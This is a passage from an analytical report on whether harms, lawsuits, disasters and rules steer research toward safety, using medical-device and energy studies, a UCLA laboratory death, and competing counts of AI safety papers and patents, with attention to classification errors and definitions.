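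During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued company's chance of applying to sell a new device of the same type in any given year fell by about 40 percent, from about 37 to 22 percent. Other companies selling that type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. New products recovered from around the second year after the case ended.

Research seems to have continued in the meantime, because the companies did not file fewer patents. Galasso and Luo think some companies held back finished work because a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Devices introduced during and after a lawsuit were also safer than earlier ones. Counting only new products would have made a delay look like a collapse in research. But lawsuits are unlikely to explain all of Cunningham and Kao's result, because patents also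 fell in their study.

The *threat* of liability can encourage research. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports a study which found that companies in American states that capped medical malpractice damages filed 14 percent fewer medical device patents, especially for specialties with frequent claims, such as surgery. Doctors who face lawsuits apparently have a reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes, and device makers respond to that demand.

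Liability can instead reduce innovation when it falls on a company with little to gain from the product. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened after patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Suppliers of such materials earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them, so the large ones stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. A cloud-computing company that became liable for its customers' AI models might similarly refuse to host them and do no safety research.

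Liability can also steer companies toward particular kinds of safety work. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect the manufacturer in court. A company worried about lawsuits would favour features that a jury can understand, whether or not they prevent the most harm.

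### Floods, earthquakes and heat

Natural disasters are also useful to study because the inventors did not cause them. *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2014) compares the damage from floods, droughts and earthquakes in a panel of countries with later patents on technology for each kind of disaster, such as flood defences, drought-resistant crops and earthquake-proof buildings.

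Miao and Popp found that disasters led to more patents on ways to reduce the harm they cause, although the size of the response differed between disasters and technologies. Damage alone would be a misleading measure of a disaster's severity, because a country with good flood defences loses less in the same storm. Miao and Popp therefore used physical measures of the hazard, such as the strength of an earthquake, to isolate the part of the damage that did not depend on how well prepared a country was.

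This is good evidence that people respond to a danger they have seen, but it mostly concerns dangers that create a market for new products. After a flood, a city may buy barriers and a farmer may buy different seed, so inventors can profit from developing them even if they don't care about the next flood. A count of flood-defence patents also doesn't show whether this work displaced other research.

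Long and Wang (2025), who studied heat in China, add that the people who innovate need not be the people exposed. For example, a company in a cool city could develop cooling equipment for a hot one. If AI works the same way, much of the safety research that follows an accident might come from universities or start-ups that sell tools to the exposed developer. A comparison of exposed and unexposed developers could then show no difference, or even a larger response in the supposedly unexposed group.

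Also in 2025, Keding and Ritterrath found that inventors personally hit by a disaster filed 8.2 percent more green patents. Of the disaster studies, this one bears most directly on the idea that frightened researchers change what they work on. Most green technology cuts emissions, which does almost nothing to protect the inventor's own home from the next flood. An inventor's personal experience also doesn't make a green invention more valuable to buyers. Something other than money therefore seems to have played a part, perhaps a stronger belief in the danger or a stronger wish to do something about it.

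The effect is fairly small, though, and it depends on having lived through a disaster. It could therefore follow a security breach at an AI laboratory or a fraud that used the company's model, but not human extinction, which no one would survive.

### How large these responses are compared with a price rise

Economists have studied how energy prices affect research for decades, which provides a comparison for the effect of accidents. Popp's 2002 paper *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* used American patents from 1970 to 1994 on technologies such as solar energy and waste heat recovery to estimate that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5 percent more patenting on these technologies, relative to patents in general (a long-run elasticity of about 0.35).

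At that rate, energy prices would have to rise about eightfold to match the 110 percent increase in safety patents after the scanner scandal. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the comparison suggests that a scare can redirect research much more than an ordinary price change. The increase was so large partly because patents on radiation safety started from a very low level and a few large companies dominated the market. A scare may also fade, whereas a government can keep a tax in place for as long as it wants.

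Aghion and colleagues studied carmakers in their 2016 paper *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so companies that sell in different places face different fuel prices. A company facing a 10 percent higher price filed roughly 10 percent more patents on clean cars, such as electric and hybrid ones, and fewer on combustion engines. Because the paper counts both kinds of patent at the same companies, it measures changes in the direction of research more directly than the disaster studies do. Carmakers that had done more research on clean cars also did more of it later, and the same was true of research on combustion engines, much as the theory of head starts predicts.

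Drivers pay for petrol every week and consider that expense when they choose their next car. Like the other evidence on energy prices, these results apply to AI only if developers lose something when their systems are dangerous.

### A death in a university laboratory

University research groups have no customers to win back after an accident, so they make a useful contrast. In December 2008 a syringe came apart in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the easily ignited chemical inside it caught fire. Sheharbano Sangji, the research assistant who was using it, was not wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. Prosecutors charged the professor who ran the laboratory, in the first criminal case of its kind, and he could have gone to prison for up to four and a half years. (He later reached a settlement that included community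 service and a $10,000 fine.)

UCLA became much stricter after the accident. It carried out about 1,100 safety inspections in 2008 and about 4,500 in 2012, and attendance at its safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. Safety officers recalled that many professors were "terrified", and some said the accident could have happened in their own laboratories.

Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, compared 512 University of California chemistry laboratories that handle chemicals or biological materials ("wet" laboratories) with 80 that do theory and computation ("dry" laboratories). They excluded the laboratory where Sangji had worked. Between 2004 and 2017, the wet laboratories' output fell by about 0.28 papers a year, or about 3 percent, relative to the dry ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Output may have dipped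 slightly between 2012 and 2015, but it then recovered.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that safety always slows research. Many scientists had expected the new rules to slow their work, and the effect seems to have been small. But the rules required training, paperwork and protective clothing, not years of safety research instead of chemistry, so we can't tell from the study how much capability research an AI laboratory would lose by moving people to safety.

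The researchers identified the chemicals UCLA laboratories used in their published work to see whether their research changed direction after the accident. They found no broad change in the use of dangerous compounds. A small number of laboratories that had used them heavily did cut back, mainly on flammable materials and on hazardous compounds that were new to them. Even these laboratories did not change their overall research agenda, judging by the text of their abstracts, although their more hazardous projects became more similar to their earlier work.

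So the heaviest users of dangerous chemicals changed the materials they used more than the questions they studied. An AI research group that ran the same experiments on better-isolated computers would be responding similarly. This would improve safety without changing the direction of research, and it would not appear in a count of safety papers.

The study also can't show why some professors gave up flammable compounds. They became more aware of the danger, more worried about their own liability and subject to stricter rules at about the same time, and any of these changes could be the reason.

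### What carries over to AI developers

The scanner makers had the largest response in these studies. An accident had already happened, customers would pay for a remedy, and the companies had some idea how to build one. All three conditions sometimes hold for AI developers, for instance when a chatbot leaks private data, but none holds reliably for catastrophic risk. The studies therefore give more reason to expect safety research on visible, frequent failures than on rare disasters.

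| Condition | What happened in other industries | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observed or feared harm | Research responded to overdoses and disasters that had already happened | Well for breaches and misuse. Poorly for extinction, which nobody can observe first and respond to afterwards |
| Customers who pay for mitigation | Hospitals bought safer scanners, and drivers facing higher fuel prices had a reason to buy cleaner cars | Well for reliability and security. Poorly for protection that mostly benefits people other than the buyer |
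| Liability | Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits delayed products but did not reduce patenting. Galasso and Luo found that suppliers with little to gain withdrew | Partly. Courts can punish ordinary accidents, but bankruptcy caps what a developer can lose in a very large one |
| Regulation | Publishing injury reports reduced the number of new devices. Stricter laboratory rules changed some chemists' materials but hardly affected their output | Partly. Rules on disclosure or conduct may make AI safer without moving researchers to safety |
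| Patentable output | Patents separated safety features from other features, and device applications recorded new products | Poorly. AI laboratories publish or keep secret much of what they do not patent |

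## Counting safety research in publications

AI researchers publish far more than they patent, so a count of papers is probably the best public guide to the direction of the field as a whole. Most important machine learning papers appear at peer-reviewed conferences. A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety research made up 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, which was still to come that year.

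Counts that define safety research differently can show a steep rise or a gentle one over the same years, and both can be correct.

### From papers to a percentage

To calculate the share of papers that are safety research, someone has to choose a body of papers, define safety research, sort the papers, check the sorting against human judgement, and divide the number of safety papers by the total. Every step before the division involves a choice that can change the result.

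Safety research's share of publications depends on which papers are counted in the total. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They excluded preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, partly because the same work could then be counted twice. *Documentation*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, describes a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles from every field, including preprints. Software identifies the AI articles in that collection, then the safety articles among them. A hospital's study of tumour detection counts as AI research in ETO's collection but would rarely appear at an AI conference such as ICLR.

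Definitions of safety research differ just as much. ETO counts research meant to make AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. That includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values, but not moral theory about fairness or most work on privacy or public policy. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) count only work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety policies, but they argue that it leaves harm to Black communities outside the field. None of the safety papers they found names those communities in its abstract.

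Keywords are the easiest way to sort papers, but "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can mean a statistical error. *Brainrot* (2026) used keywords and put safety at about 9 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, while the tracker's figure for that year was 1 percent. The tracker used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

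Silva and Oduro used similar classes but sorted the papers twice. In the first pass, they kept doubtful papers because a later pass could remove mistakes but not recover papers already dropped. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. In the second pass, they judged how central safety was to each paper and dropped those where it was a minor topic, which left 2,182.

Human readers disagree about many of these cases too. When researchers independently labelled 256 articles a second time for ETO, the two sets of labels matched for only 75 percent. A classifier trained on such labels can't classify borderline articles much more reliably than the people who labelled them.

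The tracker lists 744 safety papers among the 12,249 accepted in 2025, or 6.1 percent. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 to 999, but the total number of papers more than quadrupled, so the safety share rose 25-fold. Because the 2019 count is so small, the true growth would be half as large if the classifier had missed another nine safety papers that year.

### Three counts compared

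| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to 2026 | Safety of frontier models, including misalignment | 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in a partial 2026 |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, 2020 to 2025 | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
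| ETO | English-language AI articles of every kind, 2019 to 2024 | Also robustness, explainability and bias in ordinary systems | About 3% over the whole period |

The last figure is an estimate from ETO's published numbers. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21 percent of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10 percent of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The 56,000 safety articles are therefore about 2.8 percent of all AI articles.

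The 2 percent figure that many people still quote comes from older editions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave it for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated it for 2018 to 2023. Most of the recent rise at the conferences came after those periods.

The broadest definition gives the lowest recent share because its denominator, ETO's 2 million articles, includes a great deal of applied work by researchers in medicine, engineering and other fields who mostly use AI instead of studying how it behaves. The conference counts cover a much smaller group of researchers who develop the methods, and who are more relevant to the question of what AI developers do. A six-year total also hides any change within that period.

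The other two counts agree closely. In both, safety research made up 1.5 percent of papers in 2023. For 2024, the share was 4.2 percent in the tracker's count and 4.0 percent in Silva and Oduro's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the counts overlap in data and methods. About 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers come from the tracker's three conferences, and the two totals for those conferences match exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both projects also used DeepSeek language models with similar lists of classes. If those models tend to misclassify some kind of ordinary research as safety research, both counts will include the error.

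### Moving fairness, explainability and truthfulness

Silva and Oduro's figures can be used to recount safety papers under different definitions of safety. They found 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020, and 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers in 2025. Fairness accounts for about 40 percent of the ethics papers throughout, and the rest cover privacy, governance and similar subjects. The table below simply assumes that papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainability make up 5 percent of all papers in both years.

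| What counts as safety | 2020 | 2025 | Growth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety only | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold |
| Frontier safety and fairness | 2.3% | 8.8% | 3.8-fold |
| Frontier safety and all ethics | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4-fold |
| Frontier safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability (assumed 5%) | 5.5% | 11.4% | 2.1-fold |
| All of these | 10.1% | 17.4% | 1.7-fold |

The same research can therefore show a 13-fold increase or less than a twofold one, depending on the definition, because adding a large, stable subject to a small, fast-growing one makes the combined share grow more slowly. The rise in percentage points is much steadier, between about 6 and 7 in every row, so it is better for comparing counts that use different definitions. It also measures redirection more directly, as the amount of the field's output that now goes to something else.

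Published counts disagree in the same way. *Responsible AI* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences rose by 28.8 percent between 2023 and 2024, from 992 to 1,278. The tracker's frontier safety papers more than tripled in the same year, from 101 to 370. All accepted papers at its three conferences rose by about 35 percent, so the share on frontier safety nearly tripled. If the conferences in Stanford's count grew at a similar rate, the share on responsible AI fell slightly.

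Silva and Oduro also checked how a change of definition affects the classification of individual papers. Roytburg and Miller had sorted many of the same papers with a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and verification. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's first pass put only 27 percent in safety, 32 percent in general machine learning, 31 percent in reliability and explainability, and 10 percent in ethics. The two teams agreed much more often about ethics, with the same label for 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics.

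The 32 percent is the most problematic of these figures. The teams classify papers on reliability differently because they reasonably disagree about what safety is. But many of the papers in general machine learning merely share some vocabulary with safety research. For example, "conservative" reinforcement learning trains a system to avoid actions about which it has little data, usually to improve performance.

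The narrow definition suits a study of catastrophic danger better, but it covers only *highly capable* systems, and there were few of those in 2019. It therefore excludes some earlier work on robustness in image recognition that may have had the same purpose as the later work on language models it includes.

### How classifier errors change a trend

A classifier can miss safety papers or include papers that are not about safety. Both errors affect the measured share:

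measured share = catch rate × true share + false-inclusion rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of safety papers and wrongly includes 1 percent of all others. In a year when 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, it finds 180 of them and wrongly adds 98 of the remaining 9,800. The measured share is 2.8 percent, when the true share is 2 percent. If the true number later rises to 800 of 10,000, the classifier finds 720 and wrongly adds 92, for a measured share of 8.1 percent. A fourfold increase in safety research is therefore measured as a 2.9-fold increase.

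The wrongly included papers distort the measured share most in the earlier year, because there are so few real safety papers. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true share, in this example by subtracting 1 percentage point from the measured share and dividing the result by 0.89.

The tracker's classifier must have done better than this in 2019, when it labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety research. Even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly included no more than about 0.3 percent of the papers. If the error rate stayed constant at that level, it would hardly affect the trend.

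Errors that change over the years are a more serious problem. If the true share of safety papers stays at 2 percent but authors gradually adopt the vocabulary that the classifier recognises, it might catch half of those papers in 2019 and 90 percent in 2025. The measured share would then rise from 1 to 1.8 percent, leaving aside wrongly included papers. A language model trained mostly on recent text might well recognise recent safety papers more easily. To find out, researchers would have to measure the error rates separately for early and late years.

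To train its classifier, ETO wrote 83 rules that guessed whether an article was about safety, and some of them used the year of publication. If a recent date makes an article more likely to receive the safety label, some of the measured growth comes from those rules. The final classifier may not rely much on the date, but the possibility that it does is a good reason to put less weight on ETO's trend than on its total.

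ETO tested the classifier against its human labels. Of the articles the classifier marked as safety research, 73.1 percent were, and it found 79.8 percent of those that humans had marked. If those rates held across AI research, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, leaving ETO's total about 9 percent too high. But the labelled articles came partly from conferences and workshops on safety. Safety articles are rarer in AI research in general, so wrong inclusions probably make up a larger part of the total.

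Silva and Oduro ran a second language model from a different company on a sample of their papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of papers in the first pass, which decided whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. In the second pass, which decided whether the concern was central enough, they agreed on 85 percent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers pass, and two models that handed out the same mix of labels at random would agree about 72 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

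(0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.46 is moderate agreement on the usual scale, so the number of confirmed safety papers is fairly uncertain.

One of the researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In the first pass, the researcher agreed with the original model in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 errors were papers the model should have dropped. In the second pass, the researcher agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. This check helps, but it cannot reveal papers that both models got wrong. Missed safety papers are especially hard to find. If a reader checked 100 papers from a class of 50,000 and found one safety paper, that would suggest about 500 missed papers in the class, compared with the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro confirmed.

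Their trend still looks more reliable than their totals. In every year, the share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the strict second pass than after the lenient first pass, so the choice of pass barely affects the rise.

### Which subjects grew

| Subject | Conference tracker (2,328 safety papers) | Silva and Oduro (2,182 safety papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
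| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

Alignment training shapes a model's behaviour to match what its developers or users intend. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand such attacks. The tracker and *Whose Safety?* give very different counts for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but the two subjects together come to 584 papers in the tracker and 549 in *Whose Safety?*, about a quarter of the safety papers in each. The separate counts apparently differ because the classifiers divided the papers on attacks between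 the two labels differently.

In Silva and Oduro's data, work on understanding models fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, although the number of these papers rose from about 19 to more than 400. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 18 percent to less than 1. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew, while the number of agent foundations papers changed little, from about six in 2020 to eight in 2025.

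In the tracker, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it only in 2023. One likely reason for the difference is that Silva and Oduro classified the robustness of specialised image-recognition models under reliability. With only a few dozen safety papers a year, a small difference in classification rules can change which subject comes first.

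Few papers cover the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. These subjects account for 28 (1.3 percent) of the papers Silva and Oduro counted and 101 (4.3 percent) of those in the tracker, which includes part of 2026. The tracker shows this work growing from almost none in its early years.

This mix fits the commercial view of safety research fairly well, since alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards all make a chatbot easier to sell. Control and model organisms were also nearly absent from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted. Interpretability, the largest subject in both counts, fits the commercial view less well. Researchers who publish at conferences also have other motives, such as interest in a puzzle that needs little computing power, and many have nothing to sell.

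The numbers are low partly because Silva and Oduro left out workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well appear.

### Work that a paper count misses

A conference count omits journal articles, company reports, blog posts and preprints that never reach a conference. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website. A broader collection of safety papers, built by following references from about 350 known papers, has gathered close to 4,000 since 2020, including many preprints. The collection is biased toward work that resembles the papers it started with, but it suggests that conferences publish only part of the literature.

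Counts also miss rejected papers, which can affect the trend. Suppose 2 percent of the papers submitted to a conference are about safety. If reviewers accept a quarter of all papers, whatever the subject, safety also makes up 2 percent of the accepted papers. If reviewers become more interested in safety and accept half of the safety papers but still a quarter of the rest, that share rises to 3.9 percent, although researchers submitted no more safety work. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a similar count of papers in software engineering, warns that without data on submissions and acceptance, shares of published papers can't establish that one kind of research displaced another.

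Publication counts also don't measure effort. A student's three-month project counts as much as two years' work by a large team. A laboratory might have 50 safety researchers who each finish two short papers a year on ways to trick chatbots. If it moved them all to a long project on controlling a model that works against its developer, its output might drop from 100 papers a year to none for two years. The count would show a collapse even though the research had become more relevant to catastrophic risk. Papers also don't record how much compute the experiments used.

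A larger number of papers also does not mean that models are safer. About 94 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers rely on automated scores, which can be misleading when a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability. Fewer than 1 percent draw on systems in use. Twenty-one percent design attacks. Finding a weakness can help a developer fix it, but the immediate result of such a paper is a new way to defeat a safeguard.

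### The rise and its timing

Despite these reservations, safety makes up a larger share of accepted papers at the leading conferences than it did in 2020, under both narrow and broad definitions. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped AI papers by topic instead of starting from a definition of safety, also found that safety and robustness grew fastest.

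Some of the rise may come from relabelling, since an author can call the same training method "instruction following" one year and "alignment" the next. But relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the rise. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2023 level, Silva and Oduro would have found about 300 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. To explain the whole difference, relabelling would have to account for nearly 1,000 papers, more than three quarters of the safety papers that year.

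A better rival explanation is that the whole field turned to language models. *Brainrot* found that work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) grew from about 15 percent of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 50 percent in 2025. Most safety research in the narrow sense concerns such systems, so it would have grown even if the people studying them cared no more about safety than before. Safety's share in the tracker grew 6.3-fold over those years. Generative AI's share grew 3.3-fold, so the field's shift would leave a factor of about 1.9 unexplained.

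So safety research roughly doubled relative to research on generative AI. This ratio is rough because the two counts cover somewhat different conferences and some safety papers concern other kinds of system. Using *Brainrot*'s own keyword count of safety papers reverses the result. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers rose from about 600 to just over 2,000 while papers on generative AI rose from about 900 to 9,000, so the number of safety papers for every 100 on generative AI fell from 67 to about 22.

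The sharpest change in the narrow counts came between 2023 and 2024, when the share rose from 1.5 to about 4 percent. The rise came soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and may reflect researchers' response to a new danger, but other changes at about the same time could also explain it. Companies began to sell chatbots to millions of people and needed them to behave acceptably. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, which gave university groups capable chat models whose internals they could study. Public concern and interest from funders also grew.

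Yearly totals are too coarse to separate these causes. Authors submitted papers for ICLR 2024 in autumn 2023, and some of those papers reported work that began before ChatGPT existed.

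## What patents and company records miss

Patents were good evidence about scanner makers because those companies patented their safety features and the patent system had separate subclasses for radiation safety, so economists could count the patents. Neither condition holds for the leading AI laboratories. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), an annual count from a firm that sells patent data, lists 27 American applications from OpenAI in 2025 and 7 from Anthropic. xAI had none, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek holds no patents on its technology anywhere. Samsung applied for 682, Google for 671 and Microsoft for 585.

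Patent filings are a very poor sign of where the laboratories that matter most here direct their research, though Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, which reports the same figures, treats companies' filings as such a sign. Even if all 34 applications from OpenAI and Anthropic had been for safety inventions, they would have made up only 1.7 percent of the applications from the five companies that filed any.

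### Secrecy and the 18-month wait

An inventor who patents an invention publishes how it works and in return can stop other people from using it, usually for about 20 years. Scanner makers have good reason to patent, because a rival can buy a scanner and take it apart. An AI laboratory can protect its training methods quite well through secrecy, because it keeps them on its own computers and its customers see only the results. The laboratory would also struggle to prove that a rival had copied a patented method. IFI CLAIMS notes that some AI companies file only a few defensive patents or rely more heavily on trade secrets.

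Companies have even less reason to patent research on preventing catastrophe, because the inventor may want rivals to copy it. Patents are therefore likely to over-represent safety work that companies can sell, such as chatbot filters, and to omit much of the rest.

The patents that do exist also appear late. Patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after the inventor first files it. If a laboratory files in October 2026 for a safeguard prompted by the Hugging Face break-in that July, outsiders will probably first see it in April 2028. (The IFI figures for 2025 are affected too. Most inventions first filed that year were still secret when IFI released its count in July 2026, so the figures probably cover applications *published* in 2025.)

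SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, shows how this delay can distort a trend. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, each of which groups the applications for one invention. SoftBank has 2,985 families on generative AI, more than any other owner. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025, when they made up almost 8 percent of the world total and about 16 percent of the increase over 2024. Dating research by publication would therefore show a burst of invention in 2025 that partly reflects one company's filings in 2023. Sorting patents by filing date fixes this, but it always makes the most recent 18 months look nearly empty.

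### No agreed class for AI safety

Patent offices sort inventions into classes, but they have no agreed class for AI safety. Even AI patents in general have no settled definition. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways of identifying AI patents among those the United States granted between 1990 and 2019. One uses keywords, another uses citations to AI research, and the other two come from WIPO and the US patent office.

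The keyword method found 67,187 patents, the fewest of the four methods, and the patent office's method found 595,047, the most. Of the 735,565 patents that at least one method found, only 1.36 percent appeared in all four sets. The highest possible overlap was about 9 percent, given the size of the smallest set. Growth had recently slowed under two methods and sped up under the other two. If, hypothetically, 3,000 of these patents were about safety, they would make up 4.5 percent of the smallest set but 0.5 percent of the largest.

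The nearest attempts to classify safety patents use broader categories. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) sorted 28 patents and 164 research papers by theme, allowing several themes for each. It found explainability in 46 percent of the patents and 25 percent of the papers, and governance in 21 percent of the patents and 57 percent of the papers. The governance gap makes sense because policy arguments can't be patented. None of the review's six themes is specifically about catastrophe, and the patent sample is so small that three more patents on a theme would move its share by about 10 percentage points.

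The review cites a finding that research on how people interact with computers takes 10.5 years to reach a patent application. A company that patents its own work can be much faster, but a change that began in universities could take many years to appear in patent counts.

*Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) used language models to decide which patents describe "human-centric" AI. A manual check gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.46 for the second pass of Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, so software can apparently sort patents consistently when the category is clear enough. Companies with more of these patents had less idiosyncratic risk, which is risk specific to one company and not shared with the whole market. The study argues that the remaining classification errors are probably random, and so more likely to hide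 a relationship than create one. That assumption would be riskier in a study of exposure to catastrophic risk, because a worried company has a reason to describe ordinary inventions as safety work.

Researchers can also look at what patents cite instead of classifying the patents themselves. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) started with about 200,000 research papers and identified 1,747 on responsible AI, using software that compares the meaning of texts and keywords from an American government framework for AI risk. It then traced those papers into patents and public code. This method misses safety inventions that cite no academic papers, which may well include a lot of the work inside companies. A citation may also only acknowledge background.

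A similar study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, covered every firm with at least one American AI patent and found that about 90 percent showed no engagement in responsible AI research. Patent citations suggested that such research had little influence on commercial inventions. But the sample gives a manufacturer with one AI patent the same weight as Google, and the same rule would leave out xAI and DeepSeek today. The 90 percent figure therefore describes companies that use AI better than it describes the few that build the most capable models.

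*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found that a small set of large private firms dominates American AI patenting. In China, private firms, universities and state-owned enterprises all contribute. WIPO's leading owners of generative AI patents include State Grid, the Chinese electricity utility, with 1,144 patent families. A safety share calculated from all these patents would mostly describe large technology firms, but it would also include a power company.

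### More patents from the same research

A threat can change what a company patents without changing its research. Gabriele Lattanzio and Yue Ma found this in a study of cyberattacks, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats*. They measured each firm's exposure by searching its annual reports for cybersecurity terms, which predicted actual data breaches. More exposed firms relied more on patents and less on trade secrets, but exposure was unrelated to spending on research and development.

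A thief can sell a stolen secret formula to a competitor, and the owner may never get the secret back, whereas a patent owner can sue anyone who uses the invention, however they learned about it. *Cybersecurity risk and corporate innovation* (2023) also reports that firms exposed to cybersecurity risk filed simpler patents to speed up their innovation cycle and earned significantly lower returns on their research. Lattanzio and Ma think the returns fell partly because competitors can learn from patents what a firm is doing.

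Suppose a laboratory makes 100 inventions a year and patents 20 of them. After hackers break into a rival, it decides to patent 40. Its patent count doubles, although its engineers are doing the same work as before. If it also splits each invention into two simpler applications, the count rises to 80, four times the original number.

A breach can have the opposite effect on what companies reveal. Bocconi University's *corporate silence* describes research showing that companies become more guarded after data breaches, particularly when the breach exposes personal details such as employees' passwords. The two findings may be compatible, because fearing a future theft is different from having just suffered one, and a patent is only one kind of disclosure. A security scare at an AI laboratory could therefore raise or lower its patent count even if its researchers kept working on the same things.

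### What companies publish

Papers cover the leading laboratories much better than patents do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, collected from a public research database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

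A keyword search of titles and abstracts for safety and reliability research kept about half of the papers. A language model then filtered out roughly two thirds of those, leaving 1,178. The definition of safety and reliability research is broad, and includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products already in use, as well as alignment and interpretability.

They also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This prevents a company from getting full credit for a paper that one employee wrote with nine professors.

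| Group and counting rule | Safety papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, whole papers | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |
| Universities, whole papers | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Companies, credit divided among authors | 255 | 1,272 | 16.7% |
| Universities, credit divided among authors | 438 | 3,140 | 12.2% |

(The paper labels the third column "all generative AI", but its totals only add up if that column leaves out the safety papers. Dividing 255 by 1,272 and 438 by 3,140 gives 20 and 14 percent, which overstates both shares.)

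The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published work to safety than the universities did. However, Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have 64 and 62, so the companies' average mostly reflects Google DeepMind's work. The search may also have treated the two groups differently, because one of its keywords, "transformer", refers to both the design behind most language models and a piece of electrical equipment. Universities with engineering departments probably publish more about the equipment than the companies do, and any such papers in the data would lower the universities' safety share.

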